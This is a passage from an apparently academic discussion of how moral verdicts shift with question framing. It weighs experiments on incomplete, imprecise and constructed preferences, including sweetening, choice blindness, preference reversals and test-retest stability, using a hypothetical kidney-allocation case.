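The philosophers Messerli and Reuter tested the sweetening argument on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They asked 99 participants whether a successful career as a lawyer was better than one as an artist, worse, or neither. Another 97 compared careers at two law firms that differed only in name. They then added two extra holidays to one legal career in each comparison. Of the 42 people who had answered "neither" about the lawyer and the artist, 33 (79 percent) gave the same answer again, compared with 9 of 92 (10 percent) in the law-firm case. In a second study, participants compared going out with friends and doing sports, and 60 percent of those with no preference still had none when one option came with an extra dollar. When the choice was between two fitness clubs, 77 percent favoured the club that came with the dollar.

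Some of these people may not have cared about the bonus. When Messerli and Reuter asked whether the legal career with extra holidays was better than the same career without them, only 20 of the 33 agreed. So just under half of the 42 undecided participants gave all the answers that the sweetening argument requires. That is still far more than the one person who did so in the law-firm case.

Messerli and Reuter also tested whether people treat such options as incomparable or as roughly comparable, which for them covers both parity and rough equality. They asked 71 people who had no preference between a career as a lawyer and one as an architect how many extra holidays one career would have to offer for them to prefer it. The average was about nine. They reasoned that if the careers were strictly incomparable, people would come to prefer one only for the sake of the holidays, so those who cared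 more about holidays would need fewer. They found almost no relation between how much people cared about holidays and how many they needed (a correlation of −0.07). They concluded that parity or rough equality fits better than incomparability.

This inference is weak. It comes from one pair of careers, and rough comparability seems to predict the same relation. At the lowest weight Dora accepts, A trails B by 0.8 points, so it takes more than eight units of a sweetener worth 0.1 points each to put A ahead, or more than four if each is worth 0.2 points. On either view, people who value the sweetener more should need less of it. The correlation may be missing only because the participants' answers were too noisy to show it.

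The sweetening test is supposed to help explain order effects, but its own results in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice* (Reuter and Messerli 2017) depended strongly on whether participants had answered other questions first. Participants named two drinks, two events or two courses of study between which they had no preference, and the researchers then offered a 5 percent discount on one. Between 37 and 51 percent remained undecided. Of these, only 6 of 21 preferred the discounted drink to the same drink at full price, and only 3 of 14 the discounted event, against 17 of 29 for courses. When the researchers asked 103 other people only this last question, between 85 and 91 percent preferred the discounted option.

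The same experiments cast doubt on another proposed test, which rests on some philosophers' claim that people will toss a coin to settle an exact tie but not a hard choice. Reuter and Messerli found no significant difference between the two cases. When the choice was between courses of study, 52 percent of those who stayed undecided after the discount found a coin toss appropriate, compared with 56 percent of those the discount had swayed.

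### When people may decline to choose

Economists have looked for incomplete preferences by letting people decline to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti had 639 online participants compare gambles whose payout depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. In one half of the experiment, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two the same, or answer that they did not know. In the other half, they had to pick a gamble in each of the same 50 comparisons. To give participants a reason to be honest about not knowing, the researchers explained that an algorithm would learn from their answers and choose a gamble for them, ignoring any comparison they marked "don't know".

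About 39 percent of participants used that answer at least once, though in only about 3 percent of comparisons overall. They seem to have distinguished it from indifference. When a gamble appeared next to an exact copy of itself, 93 percent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 percent answered that they did not know. Participants also tended to say they were indifferent when two gambles had similar payouts, and that they did not know when the payouts were very different. A model that assigns each person a range of weights would predict this, because the choice of weight matters more when each option is much better than the other in some respect.

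Uncertainty about the word of the day explains little of the result. Among participants who were sure of their estimate of the probability that the word was a verb, 36 percent still answered "don't know" at least once, compared with 43 percent of the rest. In a version that stated the probability, the figure was 37 percent. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the incompleteness comes from imprecise tastes, in this case imprecise attitudes to risk. Dora's difficulty also comes from imprecision in what she values.

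Nielsen and Rigotti also compared each person's free and forced answers. When participants stated a strict preference in the free version, they chose the other gamble in the forced version 14 percent of the time. These reversals were most common in the comparisons that other participants had marked "don't know" (correlations of about 0.8). Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that reversals may reveal incompleteness that people are unaware of, in which case 98 percent of the sample had incomplete preferences, but they acknowledge that random variation in choice could also be responsible. The error reading predicts the same clustering, because when the options are close, noise reverses a verdict most easily and people are more likely to feel unsure.

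Forced answers were also less coherent. Participants violated transitivity, ranking three gambles in a circle, in 4.0 percent of forced choices and 1.7 percent of strict preferences in the free version. But including violations that involve indifference raises the second figure to 3.3 percent, so the difference is modest.

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) used real goods in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*. At a laboratory in St Andrews, 282 participants chose from 26 menus of two to five headsets. Some had to choose every time, while the others could postpone a choice at a cost of £1 or 50 pence. About a third of those who could postpone did so at least once. In this group, counting everyone who could postpone, 71 percent never contradicted themselves, for instance by choosing one headset over another in one menu and reversing the choice in a second, compared with 57 percent of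 those who had to choose.

Part of that advantage is automatic, since someone who makes fewer choices has fewer chances to contradict herself. When the researchers corrected for this by simulating people who choose at random, the gap shrank from 14 percentage points to about 4. Their personality questionnaire offers better evidence. Among participants who had to choose every time, 47 percent of the most indecisive third were fully consistent, compared with 70 percent of the most decisive third. Among those who could postpone, the figures were 78 and 72 percent, respectively. So indecisive people seem to contradict themselves mainly when they have to choose without having an answer.

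People can postpone a choice for reasons other than lacking a preference. They may want to keep their options open or learn more, and in the first of the two headset experiments participants could try the products on before their final decision. They may also be indifferent. A later experiment at St Andrews separated indifference from indecision by letting people select several options at once from menus of gift card pairs worth £20. Participants who selected everything on a menu received one of the options at random for free, whereas postponing cost 30 pence, so an indifferent person had no reason to postpone. When two options were on offer and postponing was allowed, people selected both 13.5 percent of the time and postponed 12 percent of the time. Across the whole experiment, including a group that could not postpone, models of incomplete preferences best described the choices of 22 percent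 of participants.

However, the economist Bouacida, who also recorded every option a person was willing to choose, found that allowing for incomplete preferences explained no more of the choices than the standard model did, although indifference was widespread. How often incomplete preferences appear seems to depend considerably on the goods and the method.

### From money and goods to patients

*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) is the most rigorous attempt to rule out complete preferences. Participants bet on which of two shapes was larger and could let chance decide between the bets. For each bet, they also stated what known probability of winning the same prize they would find equally attractive, as a single number or a range. Halevy and colleagues prove that if someone gives a range of 45 to 55 percent for both bets and then gives each bet an equal chance of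 being chosen, this combination is inconsistent with a very broad class of models with complete preferences. Many choices in the experiment fitted the standard model, but those that did not were often inconsistent with the broad class as well.

The experiment is designed to leave values out. Everyone wants to win the money, so people hesitate only because they cannot see which shape is larger, and they could find out with a ruler. The result shows that people can be unable to rank two options even when there is a fact about which is better. We can therefore learn little from it about Dora, who has all the relevant facts.

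None of these experiments involved a moral question. Participants chose money, headsets or gift cards for themselves, or imagined their own careers and leisure. Imprecision might be greater in the kidney case, because years of life and years of waiting do not share a scale as sums of money do. People who cannot always rank two simple gambles are also unlikely to find it easier to rank two patients. Nielsen and Rigotti found that 76 percent of participants answered "don't know" at least once when some comparisons concealed payouts or put them in long formulas. But those participants lacked information or patience for arithmetic, which is different from being torn between values.

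There are also reasons to expect less imprecision in moral choices. Someone who always gives the kidney to the patient who has waited longest has a complete ranking, apart from ties, even if it is crude. And a person deciding about someone else's life may feel obliged to reach a verdict, when she would willingly put off a choice between headsets. If she answers "don't know", she may mean that there is a right answer she has not found, which supports the ignorance account at least as well as the imprecision reading.

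Two papers bring the distinction between indifference and indecision closer to moral judgment. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) separates inner conflict from indifference in a model of moral comparisons, and argues that forced comparisons wrongly give a choice made in either state the same authority as a decisive judgment. *Indecision Modeling* (2020), which records and predicts indecision, links Chang's parity to cases where the difference between two options is too small to notice. Such cases resemble Emil's more than Dora's. Mozart and Michelangelo are easy to tell apart, and Nielsen and Rigotti's participants were most often undecided when the gambles differed greatly.

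These experiments show that some people cannot or will not rank certain options, and that they become somewhat less consistent when they have to. The larger gap in the evidence is that none of the experiments varied the moral wording of a case, so we cannot tell from them whether the people who decline to rank two patients are the same people whose verdicts change with the frame.

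## Reading the remainder as evidence that no underlying preference exists

Clara has an exact weight and Dora has a range of weights, but Felix, a new respondent, has never compared years gained with years waited when a researcher shows him the two kidney patients. He still answers promptly. According to the theory of constructed preference, people in his position form a preference while answering, so if he gives opposite verdicts on two occasions, he isn't misreporting an earlier preference either time.

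### How a question contributes to its answer

The theory goes back to gambling experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. Participants chose between two gambles and also put a price on each. Many chose the gamble with the better odds but set a higher price on the one with the larger prize. Lemli and Landy (2025) explain in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* that this pattern challenged economists' assumption that preferences are stable because they reflect a calculation of utility.

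On the constructive account, a question makes some features of the options prominent and sets the units of the reply. Someone who has to name a price thinks in money, so a large prize stands out. The respondent also retrieves general convictions, feelings and memories of similar cases. She combines all this into one answer, and the weight of each consideration depends on how much attention it happens to get. Whoever writes the question, whether a researcher or an AI system, therefore has some influence on the answer.

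Suppose Felix first has to pick one of the two patients. B's six years of waiting strike him as a very long time, and he answers as if his weight on years gained were 0.42, so B gets the kidney. Two weeks later he receives a form on which A's gain is blank, and he has to fill in the number of years that would give the two patients an equal claim. Psychologists call this a matching task. If he writes y, we can find the weight his answer implies by setting A's score equal to B's 6 points:

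yw + 2(1 − w) = 6, so w = 4/(y − 2)

Felix writes 9, which implies a weight of about 0.57. A would actually gain 10 years, more than the 9 that Felix says would make the claims equal, so his answer implies that A should get the kidney. The answer format is a frame, like wording, because it changes nothing about the patients. Changing it reversed his verdict, perhaps because filling in a number of years made him think harder about years.

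### What exists before the question

The theory has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, Felix had nothing relevant in mind before he was asked, not even general values. In the weak form, he has long believed that treatment should go where it does the most good and that people who have waited deserve their turn. But he has never worked out what follows when these beliefs conflict, so he has no stored verdict on the two patients.

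The lack of a stored verdict does not by itself show that Felix has no preference. Few people have memorised the product of 17 and 24, but anyone who works it out correctly gets 408, however the question is worded. If Felix's general values settled the kidney case the same way under every wording, he would in effect have a hidden preference, and Clara's model would fit him well. The weak form also requires that his values leave the verdict open and that the question helps to settle it.

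Dora's values also leave the result open, but only within limits, so if a wording leads her to choose B when A would gain 12.5 years, she has made a mistake. Felix's conviction that both considerations matter includes no such limits. How far the weight he gives each consideration can shift depends on how strongly a question can direct his attention, and if some wording leads him to choose B even in the 12.5-year case, his values don't make that answer an error. The two respondents may also behave differently when they are free to decline. Dora can report that her preference is incomplete, but Felix may never do so, because he has a preference by the time he replies.

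The line between imprecise values and no underlying preference is not sharp. Someone whose values exclude only absurd weights, say those below 0.05 or above 0.95, technically has imprecise values but would behave almost exactly like Felix.

### Reversals between choosing, rating and matching

The best evidence that moral rankings depend on the answer format comes from *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024), which reports six studies with 719 participants. The studies used pairs of cases in which someone kills one person to save others. In one case, the agent kills directly and violently but saves many people. In the other, the agent causes the death indirectly and saves only a few.

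*Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, a conference poster by Landy, Lemli and colleagues on the same research, reports that participants who had to choose judged it more right to kill one person directly to save 100 than to kill one indirectly to save 5 in 60 percent of pairs. Another group did a matching task, in which they filled in a missing number of lives so that the two acts would be equally right, and their answers implied the same ranking in 92 percent of pairs. When matching was compared with rating each act on a scale, the figures were 93 percent for matching and 53 percent for rating.

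A similar gap appeared when the researchers asked about a single act. Participants asked whether it was right to kill one person directly to save 50 said yes in about four of six scenarios on average. Others named the smallest number of lives saved that would justify the killing, and their answers implied that saving 50 was enough in about five and a half of the six.

To see whether individuals reverse, the researchers also had 134 students do the matching task in one laboratory session and choose or rate in another, about two weeks apart. On average, the students favoured the direct killing in 53 percent of pairs when choosing or rating and in 86 percent when matching. Since the same people did both, roughly a third of their verdicts must have changed, and more if some changed in the opposite direction.

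Landy and colleagues also found a reversal between judging acts one at a time and judging them side by side, but it was less striking. When separate groups rated the acts, with higher scores meaning more right, the indirect killing scored 1.32 and the direct killing 0.13. Side by side, the indirect killing scored 0.50 and the direct killing 0.59, nearly a tie.

Landy and colleagues conclude that people at least sometimes construct moral judgments in the moment. A defender of the error reading can reply that matching is a difficult task with a predictable bias. Suppose the direct killing saves 100 people and the indirect killing saves 5, and the form leaves the 100 blank for the participant to fill in. A participant who dislikes direct killing might start from 5 and adjust upwards to 30. Because 30 is less than 100, the researchers count this as a preference for the direct killing. If the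 form instead shows the 100 and leaves the 5 blank, she might start from 100 and stop at 40. Because 40 is more than 5, this also counts as a preference for the direct killing. So a habit of staying near the printed number could produce the whole pattern, even in someone with a firm view. A constructivist will answer that people construct their preferences from just such cues as the printed number. The two sides disagree about whether the participant had an exchange rate in mind before she saw the number, and her answer can't settle that.

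### Medical treatments

Lemli and Landy used the same method with choices closer to the kidney case. Participants judged which of two programmes for treating a fictitious cancer was more ethical to fund. One cured more patients but left them with a symptom such as migraine or chest pain during treatment, while the other removed the symptom but cured fewer. Participants favoured the more effective programme in 60 percent of pairs when choosing or rating, and in 85 percent when matching. Among 138 students who did both kinds of task at least 13 days apart, they favoured it in 44 percent of pairs when choosing or rating and 59 percent when matching.

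One might object that people answer different questions when they choose and when they match. A shopper can think that a painting is worth more than a photograph and still prefer to own the photograph. Lemli and Landy argue that this does not carry over to ethics. It seems inconsistent to hold that a 45 percent cure rate would justify the more painful treatment but that a 50 percent cure rate does not.

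Most of the shift towards survival in these studies is a general frame effect. The remainder has to come from individual departures from the trend, which Lemli and Landy also report. For each pair of treatments, 24 to 33 percent of responses reversed in the expected direction, towards survival in the matching task. Another 13 to 22 percent reversed the other way, which a shared push towards survival cannot explain.

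Roughly 40 to 50 percent of responses reversed, depending on the treatments. With overall rates like these, someone whose two answers were unrelated would reverse about half the time. A student's choice was therefore a poor guide to the choice her matching answer would imply two weeks later.

This is what we would expect if the students had no stable ranking of the treatments, but nobody did the same task twice, so we do not know how many would have changed their answers without a change of format. Lemli and Landy suggest that lapses of attention and changing rules of thumb may explain the unexpected reversals. Students who did better on a short reasoning test leaned less towards the expected reversal (a correlation of −0.25), as we would expect if some of the reversals were mistakes. The treatments were also new to all the students. Lemli and Landy note that people's preferences are more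 stable when they have made the same judgment many times, so the results may not apply to a transplant surgeon.

Instability can also come from stable differences between people. *Ethical choice reversals* (2024) studied a different pattern, the attraction effect, in which one of two options becomes more popular when a third option, clearly worse than that one, is added. It traces part of the variation in this effect to differences in how individuals rank the features of the options. An analyst who ignored these rankings might wrongly conclude that the choices reflected no underlying preference.

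### Defending the opposite of one's own answer

If people construct their verdicts, they may also be able to construct reasons for verdicts they never gave. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with a trick borrowed from stage magic. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether it is right to shelter immigrants whom the government has ordered to leave.

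Participants filled in the questionnaire on a clipboard. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had agreed that the state should not be allowed to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

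Participants corrected slightly fewer than half of the reversals, even counting those who claimed only afterwards to have noticed something odd, and 69 percent of them accepted at least one. Three independent raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. By their unanimous judgment, 53 percent of participants argued at least once for the opposite of their original view. Participants missed reversals of strong views too. The average undetected reversal moved the answer by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and participants missed almost a third of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale.

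Researchers call this failure to notice a swapped answer "choice blindness." Hall and colleagues are reluctant to infer from it that the participants had no moral views. They deliberately chose prominent issues, and they call it "a most uninviting conclusion" that half the Swedish population has no articulated attitudes about them. People with more extreme answers were also more likely to notice a reversal, as one would expect if the answers reflected actual views. And the participants were looking at what seemed to be their own written answers, which it is reasonable to trust over memory. A person can also produce arguments for a view even if they held the opposite view a minute earlier.

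The study does weaken one argument for a hidden true value. Hall and colleagues show that people can explain a verdict they never gave as convincingly as one they did, so even a fluent, sincere explanation of why Felix chose patient B is weaker evidence than it might seem that he had held the view all along. A verdict wrongly attributed to people may even influence them later. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes studies in which people who unknowingly received the option they had rejected liked it more when asked immediately afterwards.

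### Is there a rational agent underneath?

The evidence so far shows that people's answers change with how the question is asked. Someone who believes in underlying preferences can accept this and say that the question distorts how people express them. Many economists reason this way when people choose inconsistently. They try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control, and treat that as her true preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification.

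Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that preference purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. In one of their examples, an experiment with coffee mugs, students who owned a mug wanted about $7 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at about $3. Psychologists can explain the gap by the greater weight people give to losses. Neither price is obviously the mistaken one, and the explanation does not mention a true price that the students' psychology distorts.

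Infante and colleagues' main argument concerns Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is at the front of the counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly how fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, and he can follow through on any decision. Purification assumes that he would make the same choice wherever the cake stood. But knowing these facts does not settle how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If reasoning does not settle it either, he still feels drawn to whichever food is more prominent, and they can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would violate by taking it.

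Infante and colleagues argue that if SuperReasoner invents a ranking, perhaps arbitrarily, because rationality is said to require one, it is not a ranking that Joe already had. They make a similar point about the decision theorist Leonard Savage, who found that his own choices between gambles broke his axioms. He redescribed the gambles, consulted his taste again and concluded that one of his original choices had been an error. This made his preferences consistent, but it did not show that he would have reached the same preferences if he had redescribed the gambles differently.

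*On the Econ within* (Hausman, 2016) questions Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's criticisms and distinguishes Hausman's view from that of the economists they criticize. Their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), summarizes his main objections before answering them. Hausman thinks we can sometimes identify what a person prefers from ordinary facts about them. For example, if Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can tell that health matters more to him than sweets without assuming an inner agent. Where the facts are less clear, researchers could ask people about their preferences in settings that present the options without bias.

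Infante and colleagues object that Joe's regret also depends on the setting. He regrets the cake when he is standing in front of a mirror, but if he had been short of money in the cafeteria, he might have regretted having to settle for fruit. If we asked Joe which setting shows his true self, his answer might vary too. On unbiased settings, Infante and colleagues cite the long-known conflict between choosing and pricing. Neither method is obviously biased, yet the two give systematically different rankings of the same options.

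Hausman's reply works better for some cases than for others. If Joe regrets the cake almost everywhere and wants it only at the counter, it seems reasonable to call the cake a lapse. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that someone who picks the more expensive of two otherwise identical electricity tariffs has made a mistake. The reply is weaker in the kidney case, where a respondent can reflect calmly under either wording and has no temptation to resist. There may also be a way to purify preferences without assuming an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases purification on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than on the quality of the reasoning that produced them. But that still leaves a choice of what to revise, since Felix could make his attitudes fit together by giving up either verdict.

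The argument against the inner agent removes a reason for assuming that everyone has a hidden preference in every case. It doesn't show that Felix has none. It also doesn't favor constructed preferences over imprecise ones, because a person whose sound reasoning leaves a ranking open could just as well be Dora.

### Coherent trade-offs in a war

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, found that people's moral judgments were mostly consistent, whereas preferences made up on the spot might be expected to contradict one another. They asked 1,745 American adults how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. Bombing the enemy's civilians would bring a faster surrender and save soldiers on both sides. In 21 scenarios with different numbers of lives at stake, participants picked the combination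 of civilian and military deaths that felt morally right. In 15 of them, they could compromise by sacrificing some civilians to save some soldiers.

The researchers tested whether choices satisfied the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. A person's choices reveal a ranking, since she must consider whatever she picks at least as good as the options she passed over. GARP requires that these rankings never form a circle. Two of the scenarios offered these options, in millions of lives.

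| | Options (civilians spared, soldiers saved) |
|---|---|
| First scenario | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) |
| Second scenario | (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 6) |

Suppose someone picks (1, 3) in the first scenario and (0, 6) in the second. By her first choice, (1, 3) is at least as right as (0, 7), and (0, 7) is better than (0, 6) because it saves a million more soldiers at no cost in civilians. By her second choice, (0, 6) is at least as right as (1, 4), which is better than (1, 3) for the same reason. So (1, 3) would have to be better than itself:

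(1, 3) ≥ (0, 7) > (0, 6) ≥ (1, 4) > (1, 3)

No single ranking that treats more lives as better can produce both choices. A person can commit up to 152 such violations across 21 scenarios, many of them through longer chains.

To judge how hard the test is, Guzmán and colleagues simulated several kinds of respondent. Some answered at random. For others, the program drew each answer separately from those that real participants had given in that scenario, so these respondents matched the participants' average response to the numbers but were otherwise random. A third kind was consistent except for one random slip. The table gives the results for the version in which neither the civilians nor the soldiers had wanted the war.

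| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated, random | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated, random around the average response | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated, consistent with one slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |

The people who compromised matter most here, because anyone who never sacrifices a civilian or always saves the most lives passes the test automatically. Compromisers have to balance the two aims again in each scenario, and most did so without a single contradiction.

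Participants also answered all 21 scenarios a second time, in a version where either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Guzmán and colleagues call these versions frames, but consent changes what is morally at stake, so they are not frames in the sense used here. The answers changed sensibly. Sixty-nine percent of participants never sacrificed more civilians because the soldiers had volunteered, or fewer because the civilians had supported the war. This counts heavily against the strong form of constructed preference, because people with no general values would have had no reason to shift the burden so regularly onto those who had consented to the war.

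### Whether coherence survives a change of format

Guzmán and colleagues propose that the mind builds a temporary ranking for each situation, rather than retrieving a stored one, then uses it to pick the best available option and discards it. This is close to the weak form of the theory, in which people have stable values but form a ranking from them only for the occasion. As evidence that the rankings are temporary, they point out that most participants changed their answers depending on whether the soldiers or civilians had consented, while remaining consistent within each version. That inference isn't secure, because a permanent ranking that took consent into account would produce the same answers.

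The more important limit is that everyone answered in one format, by picking from a list, in a session of about 15 minutes. If Felix makes 21 choices between kidney patients with different prospects and waiting times, and the choice format keeps his weight at 0.42 throughout, his answers will all fit one ranking. If he then completes 21 matching tasks with a weight of 0.57, those answers will fit one ranking too. He will pass the consistency test both times, but the two rankings will differ on every pair of patients whose tipping point lies between 0.42 and 0.57. A person can therefore be consistent within each format without having a preference that holds across both.

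Coherence within a session could also come from a simple rule. Guzmán and colleagues argue that nobody could avoid contradictions by conscious reasoning, because that would require tracking up to 435 comparisons. But a participant who always spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers will pass the test, rounding aside, without tracking any. She might adopt this rule at the first scenario and never use it again after the session. Most people can't have followed it, though, because participants on average saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. Under the rule, that share would stay the same.

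The results of Guzmán and colleagues and of Landy and colleagues are therefore compatible, because moral answers can be orderly within one question format and still change when the format does. People may have one stable ranking that each format distorts differently, as the error reading holds, or they may construct a new ranking for each format, as the constructive reading holds. Neither experiment can show which reading is right. Participants in the war study never changed format, and those who switched between choosing and matching judged too few cases to show whether their answers in each format formed a coherent ranking.

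## Tests that could tell the readings apart, and what moral judgment data show

We know how Clara, Dora and Felix reach their verdicts because we invented them, but a researcher would have only their answers. If she asked only which patient should get the kidney, she could not tell the three apart, however many answers she collected.

### Two models, one table of choices

Suppose a questionnaire presents the kidney case in two wordings, one emphasizing years of life and the other waiting, and varies how many years A would gain. Dora's values allow any weight on years gained from 0.4 to 0.6. Each time she reads the case, she settles on a weight between 0.45 and 0.60 under the "years" wording, or between 0.40 and 0.55 under the "waiting" wording, with every value in the range equally likely. When A would gain 10 years, A wins at weights above 0.5, which make up two-thirds of the first range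 and one-third of the second. The same calculation for other gains gives the rest of the table.

| Years A would gain | A wins if the weight exceeds | Dora chooses A, "years" wording | Dora chooses A, "waiting" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.67 | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 0.57 | 19% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 67% | 33% |
| 11 | 0.44 | 100% | 70% |
| 12 | 0.40 | 100% | 100% |

Someone with a fixed weight of 0.51, who truly favours A in the 10-year case, could produce every percentage in Dora's table. This would happen if the "years" wording raised her reported weight by 0.015 on average, the "waiting" wording lowered it by 0.035, and noise moved it by up to 0.075 either way, with every amount equally likely. Her reported weights would then run from 0.45 to 0.60 under the "years" wording and from 0.40 to 0.55 under the "waiting" wording. Someone with a fixed weight of 0.49, who truly favours B, would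 also produce this table if the noise were the same and the wordings shifted her reported weight by +0.035 and −0.015 respectively. So would Felix, if the two wordings happened to direct his attention in the right proportions.

This does not depend on the numbers chosen. Let W be the weight a person acts on in frame f, and k the tipping point of a case. Choices reveal only

P(chooses A in frame f) = P(W > k)

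for each frame and each tipping point. On the error reading, W is a hidden value plus a distortion plus noise. On the imprecision reading, it is a point that the frame selects from a range. Whatever distribution W has, we can find distortions and noise that produce it around almost any hidden value, and any set of bounded errors will fit inside some range. Collecting more answers makes the percentages more precise without bringing the researcher closer to an explanation.

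Sweetening one option does not separate these models as long as people have to choose. If A gains an extra half year in the 10-year case, the chance of choosing A rises under every model to 86 percent with the "years" wording and 53 percent with the "waiting" wording. To tell the models apart, the researcher has to let people decline to choose, give them more time, or ask what they think of their own contradictions.

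### What each reading predicts

| Test | Error around a hidden true value | Imprecise values | No underlying preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a question in the same frame | Answers scatter around one value, and verdicts change only near the tipping point | Verdicts change only in cases the range leaves open | Verdicts hold while the cues stay the same, with no fixed limit on which cases can change |
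| Longer deliberation | Verdicts from different frames converge on the same patient | The frames still disagree, or indecision replaces the verdicts | Verdicts may settle, but on the patient the frame favoured |
| Sweetening, with freedom to decline | A small bonus matters only in near-ties | A small bonus leaves the choice open and a large one settles it | The bonus needed varies with the frame |
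| Offering "cannot decide" | Few people use it, and verdicts still change | People use it where their forced choices change, and their other verdicts hold | Few people use it, and verdicts still change |
| Showing people their two conflicting answers | They disown the same answer whichever they see first | They stand by both as acceptable | They keep one, and which one depends on the presentation |

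None of these tests is decisive alone. A framing effect that survives deliberation does not refute the error reading, because some distortions may be like optical illusions, which persist however long we look. Deliberation would support the error reading only if people who started from different wordings ended up choosing the same patient.

The "cannot decide" option has a similar weakness. Someone with a precise hidden weight may still choose it because she doubts her own judgment, so the test depends on whether the verdicts she still gives stop changing with the wording. If they do, her earlier reversals probably came from having to answer. If they do not, she could still be like either Clara or Felix, and the researcher needs to see how she reacts to her own conflicting answers to tell which.

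### How often verdicts change when the wording does not

To measure the effect of a frame, we need to know how often people change their verdicts without one. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong analysed the answers of 288 people who judged six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone could sacrifice one person to save others. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. The dilemmas came in the same order both times, with only the characters' names changed to make the repetition less obvious.

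On average, 14 percent of participants crossed the scale's midpoint from one session to the other. The share ranged from 8 percent for the case of a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs to 20 percent for that of a visitor to a chemical plant who could divert poisonous gas from five workers to one. Just over half of the participants reversed at least one of their six verdicts, but only about 5 percent reversed three or more. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, so most were too large to be wavering around the middle of the scale.

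A third session, with 241 people in the final analysis, tested whether participants had changed their minds for reasons. Such changes should last, but people who had reversed a verdict once were more likely to reverse it again the following week, with odds almost five times those of people who had not. About 16 percent of participants reported changing their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and they accounted for fewer than one in five reversals. Verdicts on dilemmas do not seem unusually unstable, because Rehren found that answers to two general moral questionnaires were about as stable.

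The "neither" option was a rough version of "cannot decide". About 5 percent of participants switched to it between the first two sessions and about 6 percent switched away from it, far fewer than switched from one side to the other. If most of the unstable participants had imprecise values and knew it, we might have expected more of them to choose "neither". But "neither" could also mean that the act is optional or that the reasons balance exactly, so this is only weak evidence against imprecision.

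These reversals set a baseline for any experiment on framing. Suppose a person chooses A with probability p₁ in one frame and p₂ in another, independently each time. Two answers in the first frame conflict with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), and two answers in different frames conflict with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). A little algebra gives

conflict between frames − average conflict within frames = (p₁ − p₂)²

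In the 10-year case, Dora's answers conflict 44 percent of the time when the wording stays the same and 56 percent of the time when it changes. Switching from the "waiting" to the "years" wording doubles her chance of choosing A from one-third to two-thirds, and the 11-point difference in conflicts is the square of that one-third increase. A researcher who counted only reversals between wordings would attribute them to the wording, although most would be expected even without the change.

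### Showing the same people different wordings

The average effect of wording quoted at the start comes from *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 109 articles and 49,564 participants. The same people saw both the positive and the negative wording in only 19 of the articles.

Those 19 articles gave an average effect of 0.67 standard deviations, compared with 0.50 when different people saw each wording. McDonald and colleagues warn against comparing the two numbers, because the 0.50 is the average shift divided by how much people's answers vary, whereas the 0.67 is the average shift divided by how much people's shifts vary. The second measure is more relevant to the remainder. If individual shifts followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.67 standard deviations, about a quarter of people would move against the trend. This calculation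 is rough because it pools very different experiments and noise contributes to the variation. Still, it doesn't support the assumption, required by Goldin and Reck's method, that a frame pushes everyone in the same direction.

The general effect is modest. On a case that divides people evenly, shifting everyone's leaning by half a standard deviation would move about 20 percent of them across the midpoint. A shift of 0.22, the analysts' estimate after correcting for publication bias, would move about 9 percent. In the three-wave study, 14 percent crossed the midpoint without any change of wording. McDonald and colleagues found similar effects whether or not lives were at stake (0.51 and 0.43, not a statistically significant difference), so there is no obvious reason to expect the kidney case to be an exception.

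Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of framing effect on the same people and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. To find out how many of people's reversals the frames caused, however, we also have to repeat each frame and subtract the reversals that happen when the wording stays the same.

### Whether reflection removes the effect

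If people misreport their values because they answer too quickly, slowing them down should reduce the errors. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. Half had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. The instructions had some effect, since these participants took a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for the rest.

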